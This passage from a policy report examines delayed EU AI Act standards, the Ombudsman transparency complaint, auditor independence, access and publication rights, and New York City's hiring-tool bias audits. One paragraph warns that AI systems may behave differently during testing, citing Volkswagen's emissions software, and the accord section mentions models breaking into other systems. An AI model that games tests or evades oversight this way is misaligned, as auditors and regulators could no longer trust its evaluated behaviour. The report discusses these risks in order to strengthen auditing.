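| Final vote | Before August 2025 | Optional after a decision of October 2025 |
| Adoption by CEN and CENELEC | August 2025, later the end of 2026 | 12 July 2026 |
| Commission review and citation | Before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply | 14 October 2026 |

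The date of the agreed draft and the enquiry's closing date come from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for people outside the committee. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives the enquiry's opening date. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records the adoption and the citation, which was made through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

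The group took almost 29 months from the first request to agree on a draft, about 70% of the time between request and citation. The enquiry lasted twelve weeks, adoption followed just under six months later, and the Commission took another three months to review and cite the text. If the Act's original timetable had held, the citation would have come ten weeks after providers had to comply.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, for providers in any sector. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission's checklist generally favours requirements about a product over requirements about a company, but Article 17 is about the company. EN 18286, like ISO/IEC 42001, therefore does not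 specify how well a particular product must perform.

### The standards still missing

The other nine areas had no cited standard when EN 18286 reached the Official Journal. According to ETUC's newsletter, their drafts were at widely different stages in November 2025. The cybersecurity draft had gone to the committee's leadership and the Commission for a preview before its enquiry. The logging standard, which ISO leads, was about to enter a three-month ballot. The risk management group had settled its disputes over definitions and was working through objections to the chapter on the risk management process. The committee had only recently approved new scopes for the documents on transparency and human oversight, and on accuracy and robustness. The groups working on datasets and on bias hoped to have a first working draft in December.

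The bias standard, prEN 18283, matters most for many of the uses in this report. It will help determine how providers test for bias under Article 10 of the Act and what counts as fair. Its draft opened for public comment in October 2026, a year after the quality management draft (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). Until the Commission cites the standard, a provider of a hiring tool can choose its own fairness measure and argue that it satisfies Article 10. A national authority can disagree, and there is no agreed text to settle the dispute.

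CEN and CENELEC are also preparing a guide to how the standards fit together, which could help companies plan. But StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* notes that the guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

The Commission could fill a gap with "common specifications", technical rules that it writes itself under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance, and that it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not meet the law's requirements. The Commission reasonably values the consensus behind an ordinary standard, but its preference left the timetable to a committee that had already missed its deadline.

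### The dispute over the shortened procedure

By autumn 2025 no draft had reached public enquiry, although the finished standards had been due in August. On 30 September the technical board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work stopped registering new AI projects that were not part of the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the two organisations asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to be published without a final vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

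CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends both measures as exceptional and temporary, meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The working groups would still see each of the six drafts and could make final comments, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. If a standard skipped the final vote, the committee would address the comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start immediately after publication.

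Some experts in the working groups objected, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to address their concerns. The new arrangement gave them less control over the text. A working group normally writes its own draft and argues over each clause, but under this arrangement it received six texts "for information and final comments". Deferring comments to the next version is a more serious problem. Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a draft on accuracy lets providers choose an easy test set. If enough national bodies have voted yes, CEN and CENELEC can publish the draft without fixing the flaw. If the Commission then cited it, providers would have the presumption of conformity until the revision was finished.

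As a safeguard, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard if its review finds a serious fault. Once it has cited a standard, national governments and the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. These powers depend on officials noticing a fault that an outside expert may already have described in the enquiry.

The measures also differ in how much time they could save. Skipping the final vote shortens only the period after the enquiry. For EN 18286 that period lasted less than six months, and the standard would have missed its August 2025 target even without it, because the enquiry ended in January 2026. The small drafting group addressed the stage that had taken more than two years. It was the better measure, and it kept more of the ordinary checks because each text still had to go through the enquiry.

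Neither measure was enough to meet the new target for the whole set. A draft standard on bias that opened for comment in October 2026 could not go through a twelve-week enquiry and be finished by the end of the year.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 about who was writing the standards. It said a few large companies dominated the work. It cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice to argue that the public should be able to see how standards are made. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory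 wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and its working documents, to have consultants name their clients, and to improve the balance of interests.

On 28 August 2025, the Commission answered the group's May request, writing that it held no document showing whom the experts worked for. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation when sharing information from meetings. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) had also written that it was not responsible for the content CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it.

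In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted more responsibility, acknowledging a duty to monitor the process and check the results. It said about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it refused to release the working papers. It argued that the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect before it is cited, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that industry should be expected to take an active part, because the work needs technical specialists and companies are the main users of the standards.

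The Commission had no official statistics on the balance of interests, but it pointed to a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates, but it is weak, because the count does not show who drafts the clauses and because a person who answers "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the names of such clients disclosed. Large technology companies do not control all of the work, since Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286.

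Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote to the Commission again on 30 April 2026. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* credits the Commission with clarifying its monitoring and its efforts to include more people. Anjinho still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from CEN and CENELEC. She also noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest in finished standards extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

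Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, 2026). The announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), still included a request for improvement, because the Ombudsman considered the problem Corporate Europe Observatory had identified worth fixing. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on the request, but lawmakers could. They have an opportunity because the Commission has proposed a new law to replace the one that governs its dealings with the standards bodies, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026).

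Officials at a national authority may have to presume that a hiring tool complies because the provider followed a standard. Because of the secrecy, they may be unable to find out who argued for the standard's threshold or what objections the committee rejected.

### Testing the explanations for the delay

People who follow the committee offer several explanations for its slowness. The drafts make it possible to compare these explanations, because some drafts moved a year ahead of others even though the same committee worked on them all under much the same rules.

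The most common explanation for why standards take years is the need for consensus. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes a committee of hundreds of experts from 35 countries, which people in the field consider the largest and most inclusive they have seen. A committee that large must slow the work to some extent. But the same working group handled both quality management and risk management, and in October 2025 it agreed unanimously on the first while objections to the second were still outstanding, so size matters less when members have little to disagree about.

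Smith also points out that the Commission asked for standards in areas where no established practice exists. The order in which the drafts arrived supports this. The draft on quality management, where companies have used standards for decades, came first. The draft on bias in high-risk AI, which had no accepted general standard, is a year behind. Even for quality management, the committee had no text it could simply adopt. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because it differs fundamentally from the AI Act in the meaning of "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. ISO defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage the risk to its own business very well under the ISO standard and pay little attention to a rejected job applicant. The lack of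 precedents therefore explains why some drafts lag behind others, but even the quality management draft, which had the best precedents, took more than two years.

Fundamental rights also make the standard harder to write. European product standards have traditionally dealt with safety, where engineers can agree on how much heat or load a product should withstand, but discrimination is harder to reduce to a test. Napolitano cites 2025 decisions by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator, which both found that Facebook's algorithm delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way. Those bodies could examine evidence about one company's conduct, whereas the committee has to specify in advance how thousands of providers should test systems for hiring, lending and policing. Any number it sets will be a political choice as well as a technical one. Hennessy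 and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, see a dilemma for the EU, which has strong reasons to delegate technical rules to private bodies and equally strong reasons to keep control of such politically important rules.

This is probably the main reason the bias draft is so late. It explains less about the cybersecurity draft, which was nearly ready for its enquiry in November 2025 but was not cited before EN 18286.

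The effect of money on the delay is harder to assess. CEN and CENELEC do not normally pay the experts, who either work on their employers' time or volunteer. Smith lists the standards organisations' limited resources among the causes of delay. The EU provides some support. Its StandICT.eu programme has distributed over €7 million to more than 900 experts across all information technology, or a little under €8,000 each. ANEC, the European consumer organisation in standardisation, receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on every kind of product. Sums of this size can cover attendance at meetings more readily than months of drafting. Full-time drafters would plausibly have finished sooner, which is one attraction of the permanent audit standards boards that some researchers propose, but nobody has compared paid and unpaid groups on the same AI standard. Unpaid work more clearly affects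 who takes part, because a large company can spare an employee for two years more easily than a charity can.

The committee has spent some of its energy on disputes over participation and working methods, and Smith describes heated debates about both. These disputes cannot explain much of the original delay. Corporate Europe Observatory filed its complaint only weeks before the August 2025 target, when no draft had yet reached public enquiry, and the argument over the shortened procedure began after the committee had missed that target.

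Rapid technical change explains why standards become outdated better than it explains why they arrive late. ISO's AI committee plans to amend two 2022 documents on basic AI concepts to take account of agents. But when the Commission reviewed the European drafts in February 2025, the main faults it found were in how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards related to one another, and their structure and scope. The drafts could have had the same faults even if AI had not changed for three years.

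Smith's older examples suggest that the European process is slow even for simpler products. The revision of EN 197-1, the cement standard, has been under way for more than a decade, even though cement already has standards, changes slowly and raises few questions about discrimination. Makers of radio equipment waited until 2025 for harmonised standards on some cybersecurity duties. Without those standards, nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products.

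Given that history, the AI timetable was unrealistic from the start. It gave the committee 27 months to write a complete set of standards for a law that was not yet final, and the request that matched the final law arrived only in the year the work was due. Better funding and a calmer committee might have saved some months, but would be unlikely to have produced new requirements in ten areas by August 2025.

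### New dates for high-risk systems

EU lawmakers responded by postponing the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

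Its preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Having a complete set of standards in 2025 would therefore have removed only one of the stated reasons.

According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules apply only once the necessary standards and other support were in place. That would have spared providers from complying without guidance, but it would also have given companies with experts on the committee a reason to welcome every further delay. The final law has fixed dates, so the obligations will begin whether or not the committee has finished. Providers can comply without harmonised standards, but they then have to show in their own way that they meet the law, and authorities have to judge each explanation separately.

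The bias standard may be ready only just in time. The Commission cited EN 18286 about fifty weeks after its enquiry opened. At the same pace, it would cite the bias standard between mid-September and mid-October 2027, seven to eleven weeks before the rules apply to hiring tools. Providers would have very little time to run new tests and fix any problems they find. The standard would miss the deadline if the enquiry vote were negative or the Commission refused to cite the text.

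The postponement also exempts more products from the rules. A provider that lawfully puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the start date can generally keep selling it without new obligations unless the design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without ever meeting the bias standard, while a competitor's tool launched a month later would have to satisfy Article 10.

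The committee will have more standards to write in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an addition to Article 40 of the AI Act that requires the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the Act and existing product law together. The maker of an AI-based medical device could then follow one set of tests and documents for both laws. Lawmakers want these combined standards without undue delay, but they also want the drafters to base them on AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited, and so far there is only EN 18286 to build on.

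## Choosing the auditor and securing access

A public body that wants a hiring tool audited before the European standards are ready has to write the missing rules into a contract. The contract determines who pays the auditor, what other business the auditor may do with the company, what expertise the audit team needs, what the company must show the team, and who may publish the findings. An official who receives a finished audit should check the same terms, because a weak term can leave a serious fault undetected even if the auditor was honest and made no calculation errors.

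### Who pays

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, which can distort the result even if nobody lies. Suppose the recruitment platform described earlier asks three firms how they would audit its ranking tool. The first would test the ranking model alone and get an impact ratio of 0.93, while the other two would use the methods that give 0.72 and 0.66. The platform hires the first firm and gets an accurate report, and nobody outside hears about the methods it turned down.

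That firm probably charges the least as well, since it has the least to examine. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Auditors who want to keep a contract know that clients can change auditors from one year to the next, as the social network X did under the EU's Digital Services Act.

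A regulator could instead appoint the auditor and either bill the company or pay from its own budget. The company would no longer choose the audit method, though it would still control most of the evidence. An agency that pays for audits itself can afford fewer of them, so public funding suits a handful of important systems better than thousands of hiring tools.

An audit labelled "third-party" may or may not have been done by a firm under contract to the company it audited. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a firm paid by that company can still count as a third party. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls the same firm a second party because of the contract, and keeps "third-party" for reviewers without one, such as those a government appoints. It adds that the line is often blurred in practice and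 that people call both kinds "independent", so an official should ask who signed the contract.

### What independence excludes

Rules on independence mostly list relationships that an auditor may not have. New York City's rules for bias audits disqualify anyone who was involved in using, developing or distributing the hiring tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't be employed by the employer or the vendor, or have a direct financial interest in either.

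The Digital Services Act is stricter about audits of very large online platforms. An audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the twelve months after it. The firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform still pays the firm's fee, but the fee can't depend on the result.

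The ban on other services is meant to stop auditors from reviewing their own work. Groves and colleagues list data cleaning as a "pre-audit service" that some firms offer. Suppose the platform hires a firm to clean its records, and the firm deletes 200 applicants because they have no score. They have no score because the employment-gap filter removed them. The firm's audit team then receives 800 clean records and correctly computes 0.93. An auditor who had not prepared the data would have been more likely to ask about the other 200 people. The Digital Services Act's wording would probably rule this firm out, but cleaning data less clearly counts as "developing" a tool under New York's rules.

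Independence also has a drawback, because outsiders know less about the system. Groves and colleagues point out that internal teams understand their own systems and can spot risks that come from decisions made during development. One of their interviewees suggested doing an internal technical audit first and then having an outsider check compliance. This seems a good use of both, provided the outsider receives the internal findings and is free to test other things.

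In the EU, an official may find that no independent organisation has examined a hiring tool. Member states designate "notified bodies", independent organisations that, according to Verma and colleagues, examine a provider's documentation and risk management and test its system. But the AI Act requires their assessment mainly for certain biometric systems, and a provider of hiring software normally carries out its own conformity assessment.

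### Rules for certifiers

Firms that certify AI management systems must follow more detailed rules than most other AI auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. Under the general standard, certifiers may not sell consultancy on management systems, and anyone who advised a client may not audit that client for at least two years afterwards. Certifiers must do the initial audit in two stages, return at least once a year, and reassess the client every three years. The general standard also treats the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality, which certifiers must manage but need not avoid.

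ISO/IEC 42006 adds the requirements specific to AI. A certifier must have auditors who understand AI systems and their risks, and must allow enough audit time for the organisation's size and use of AI. An information security specialist who has never examined training data shouldn't qualify on general audit experience alone.

The standard applies only to certification against ISO/IEC 42001, so it contains no rules for a firm that calculates impact ratios or measures the accuracy of a medical scanner. It doesn't give individual auditors a qualification they could take to another employer. It also can't make ISO/IEC 42001 more precise. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of that standard's criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". The client can keep the audit report confidential, so an outsider may learn only that the certificate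 is valid and which activities it covers.

### Which qualifications count

Nobody has settled what an AI auditor should know. For *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees came from audit firms, organisations that test advanced models, standards bodies, and firms that train or certify people in AI governance. The researchers asked what AI assurance is for, what part an outside profession could play in it, and what would make it work.

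The interviewees agreed that an audit requires knowledge of technical methods, law and policy, and risk management. Most thought that a team of specialists would do better than one person who knew a little of each. The errors a team misses depend on which specialist it lacks. A statistician who doesn't know employment law might accept the platform's view that people removed by the filter were never "applicants". A lawyer who can't read the code may not notice that the tested version differs from the one employers use. Auditors also need to understand the field they are auditing because, as one put it, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." Someone who knows statistics and law but not recruitment might assume that recruiters read all 200 names on a list when they stop at 50.

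The interviewees did not agree on much else. Some, particularly those with a background in finance, wanted to reserve the word "audit" for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as shorthand with clients. The interviewees described so many different methods that the researchers could not identify a coherent set of activities that make up AI assurance. Nearly all of them favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many proposed their own organisation.

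Fifteen interviewees can't represent the whole field, and Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial. The interviewees also had reason to favour a larger market for their services. Those who agreed to be named include the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, both of which train and certify AI auditors, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which sells a certificate in AI governance. The interviewees' doubts are therefore more convincing than their enthusiasm. One with a stake in certification said that some certificates "just look nice" and that it was hard to tell these from the ones that show real ability. Another said that experienced practitioners don't need one more certificate. If those practitioners don't get certified, clients could come to see a certificate as a sign of inexperience.

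A general certificate could also do harm if it made an auditor overconfident. Someone who learned to audit hiring tools might approve a credit model without knowing that a bank has repayment data only for the applicants it accepted. And certificates go out of date. An interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents are 80% different from those for existing generative models. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the most advanced systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

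Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, for example in technical testing, risk management and law, with extra qualifications for particular sectors. They also report calls for a way to punish malpractice. Their evidence suggests that auditors could be certified now in some narrow skills, such as measuring bias in a conventional scoring model, but that the field isn't ready for a general licence to audit AI. An agency would do better to ask an auditor for previous reports on the same kind of system and the names of the people who will do the work.

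### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) starts from much the same problem. It counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, but describes the quality of what they sell as unclear. Certificates in AI assurance existed by then, but no organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, issued any of them.

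The government considered three ways to raise quality: certificates for individual auditors, a quality mark for particular procedures such as a bias audit, and accreditation for whole firms. The quality mark comes closest to solving the problem of the three firms with three different ratios, because it could require all of them to count the same applicants. The government decided it was too early for one, since best practice is still emerging and a mark might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It also worried about the cost to small firms. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity scheme, takes six months to a year on average.

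Accrediting firms poses a similar difficulty, because UKAS needs a standard to accredit them against. UKAS had begun a pilot for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, but few other suitable standards existed, so the remaining option was to start with individual auditors.

The choice leaves some of the most serious weaknesses untouched. A certified auditor, for example, can still work for a firm that won the contract by offering the narrowest audit. But the choice is understandable, because the skills gap is real. Government research with the Alan Turing Institute found that audit firms rely on training their own staff because relevant courses are expensive and of little practical use. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, a practitioner named Miller says that no university course exists and that people teach themselves.

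Progress since then has been mostly organisational. In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* says the consortium will run for an initial year. It will write a voluntary code of ethics, draw up a skills framework, and work out what information auditors need from their clients. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls these the building blocks of a future certification scheme, which would probably begin with auditors. When the consortium started, the field had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards, so a certificate based on its work is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

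The consortium's members know the field, and several have something to gain from its work. The British Standards Institution, which already sells a service for auditing algorithms and testing datasets, will help define the skills that its competitors' auditors need. techUK, a trade association whose members build and use AI, leads the industry advisory group. The Ada Lovelace Institute belongs to the consortium, as does Adam Leon Smith, whom Groves and colleagues interviewed for their study. These interests don't make the work unsound, but an official using the finished framework should check whether the skills it requires are simply those that the members' own staff already have.

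The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round planned for spring 2026. The fund mainly targets highly capable AI, so it may do little to help someone auditing a tool that ranks job applicants.

### What the auditor may see

A well-qualified auditor with no conflicts of interest can still miss a fault the company doesn't show them. The UK government lists what an auditor may need: the system's intended uses and limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, arrangements for monitoring and changing it, and documents about how the company manages it. The table shows what the main kinds of access mean for the ranking tool.

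| What the auditor sees | What it can reveal | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Different scores for invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex | The filter, if none of the invented CVs has an employment gap |
| Documents | The filter exists, and why the platform added it | Software that doesn't match its description |
| Applicant data and logs | How many women and men the filter removed | Past recruiters' prejudice, if the records treat it as fact |
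| Model internals | A stand-in for sex, such as membership of a women's sports team | How recruiters use the scores |
| Staff | Recruiters stop reading after the top 50 | Anything the staff don't know or won't admit |

These kinds of access are most useful together. The auditor learns from the logs that 500 women and 500 men applied and that the filter removed 200 of the 1,000, and from the recruiters that only the top 50 names matter. The shortlist contained 17 women and 33 men, so the selection rates are 3.4% (17 of 500) for women and 6.6% (33 of 500) for men, a ratio of 0.52. None of the three audit firms would have reported a ratio that low. Including every applicant also strengthens the evidence, because luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 3% of the time, compared with 15% when the auditor counted only the people who had passed the filter.

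Output tests can also mislead if a system behaves differently during testing. Groves and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that made their emissions look lower under test conditions. A laboratory measuring exhaust in the usual way would have got an accurate reading, but not one that reflected the cars' emissions on the road. AI auditors can reduce this risk by comparing test results with logs from ordinary use.

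Companies have some good reasons to refuse access. Applicants' records are private, and a copy of the model would be valuable to a competitor. The government's roadmap also warns that a company unsure of what an auditor needs may hand over too much. Britain's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted "secure enclaves", protected computing environments in which an outsider can run tests without taking the model or the data away. Enclaves help protect confidential material, but they cannot supply records that a company never kept. Verma and colleagues report that many developers regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that poor logging is common.

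Auditors complained about such obstacles before most of the current standards existed. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 AI auditors and surveyed around 400 auditing tools. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but far less help with discovering harms or getting anyone to act on an audit. They concluded that auditors needed infrastructure for accountability as well as better tests.

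Since then, certifiers have gained a standard, ISO/IEC 42006, and Britain has begun to organise an auditing profession. Access has changed less for auditors of everyday systems. The UK roadmap still listed lack of information among the main barriers in September 2025, and in June 2026 the new consortium was only starting to map what auditors need. Access has changed most at the companies that build the most advanced models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's other evaluators get less. Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, so it gives an auditor of hiring software no enforceable right to similar access.

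### Who may publish

An auditor who finds the 0.52 still needs permission to disclose it. If the platform controls publication, it can publish only the parts it likes, or commission several audits and publish one. Suppose the tool is so close to the permitted limit that each audit, using a fresh sample of applicants, has an even chance of passing it. A platform that commissions one audit gets a pass half the time. If it commissions three and can choose which to publish, it gets at least one pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Every report would be correct, but anyone who saw only the published one would be misled. Requiring every audit to be registered before it begins would expose this, as long as the register also recorded the outcome.

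It isn't always sensible for an auditor to publish a full report, because it could contain applicants' personal details or describe an unfixed security flaw. A contract can let the company redact narrow categories of information, provided it visibly marks each redaction and leaves the conclusion to the auditor. The contract should also state whether the auditor can give the full version to a regulator.

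Anthropic's arrangement with METR follows part of this pattern, since the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. That depends largely on how the company uses its power to redact, and on whether evaluators who publish unwelcome findings keep their access.

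### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text under which companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls are meant to cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

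The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to a same-day report by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the text doesn't specify the external auditor's qualifications, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls and give it a narrow scope, while the other might hire specialists who have no other business with the company and let them test whatever worried them.

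Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and the A-LIGN commentary calling for rules for auditors also came from a company in the same business. Minimum qualifications would probably bring both firms more work and keep out some cheaper rivals. But Desai also wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships and submit to independent quality reviews, which would burden Schellman too. The main criticism holds regardless of who makes it, since New York City and the EU both explicitly limit auditors' ties to the companies they audit.

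The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In early December they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Each company has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It then has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it aims for the board committee to meet by the same date.

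This order could cause trouble because the auditors may arrive a month before the companies have to finish the standards for the controls being audited. A company short of time could easily ask its new auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be judging its own work. Under the Digital Services Act, giving an online platform such advice would disqualify the audit firm for a year, but the accord has no such rule. The companies have also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for the industry, so the organisations under audit may write most of the criteria.

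The companies could avoid the worst of this by publishing their contracts with auditors, including the scope, the access and any other business between the two. The December commitments don't call for such disclosure or set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

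## Carrying out a bias audit of a hiring tool

A government can also write an audit's terms into law, as New York City has done for hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars an employer or employment agency from screening people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

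The city council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then wrote detailed rules, taking comments on two drafts, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Neither the law nor the rules appear to have changed since. In August 2026 the department's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked only to the 2021 law and the original rules. That autumn the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. By then, state auditors had found 17 potential violations among companies where the city had found few, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits.

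### When a tool "substantially assists" a decision

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The law applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists three uses that meet this test: relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other single criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgement.

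Suppose three employers use the recruitment platform's ranking tool. The first interviews the top 50 without considering anything else, so the law applies. The second combines the tool's score (40%) with a work sample (30%) and a recruiter's rating (30%). The law applies here too, because the score carries the most weight. The third gives the three criteria equal weight, so it doesn't need an audit. An unfair score hurts an applicant almost as much at the third employer as at the second.

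Few recruiters use written percentage weights, so an official would usually have to infer the weights from records. If recruiters interviewed 48 of the tool's top 50 candidates, the employer will struggle to argue that the score counted no more than the CV. The overlap isn't conclusive, though, because a recruiter who never saw the scores might have picked many of the same people.

The law probably doesn't cover the platform's employment-gap filter. The rules cover a tool only if a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and how much each one matters. Here an engineer made both choices by deciding that the filter should look for gaps and reject anyone with a long one. An employer could therefore use the filter alone without an audit, even though it let through 350 of 500 women (70%) and 450 of 500 men (90%), a ratio of 0.78, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

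Whether the law applies also depends on where the job is and who the software assesses. According to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the job must be based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. An employment agency located in the city is covered wherever the job is. Software that searches a database of CVs and decides whom to invite to apply is exempt, because those people haven't applied for a position yet.

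### What a missing audit shows

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) looked at the law from an applicant's side. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

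Some of the other 95% may have been complying with the law. An employer may have no audit on its website because it doesn't use an automated tool, or because it has decided, perhaps correctly, that its tool doesn't substantially assist decision-making. Other employers may be in breach. They may never have heard of the law, may be using the tool while they look for an auditor, or may have a finished audit that they prefer not to publish. They may also have posted the audit where nobody can find it, although the rules require a clear and conspicuous place. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate a rate of non-compliance because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

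The replies from employers support this reading. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, which is a legal way to avoid an audit. Another had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Employers with something to hide were presumably less likely to reply, so these answers don't show how many of the employers that didn't reply were exempt.

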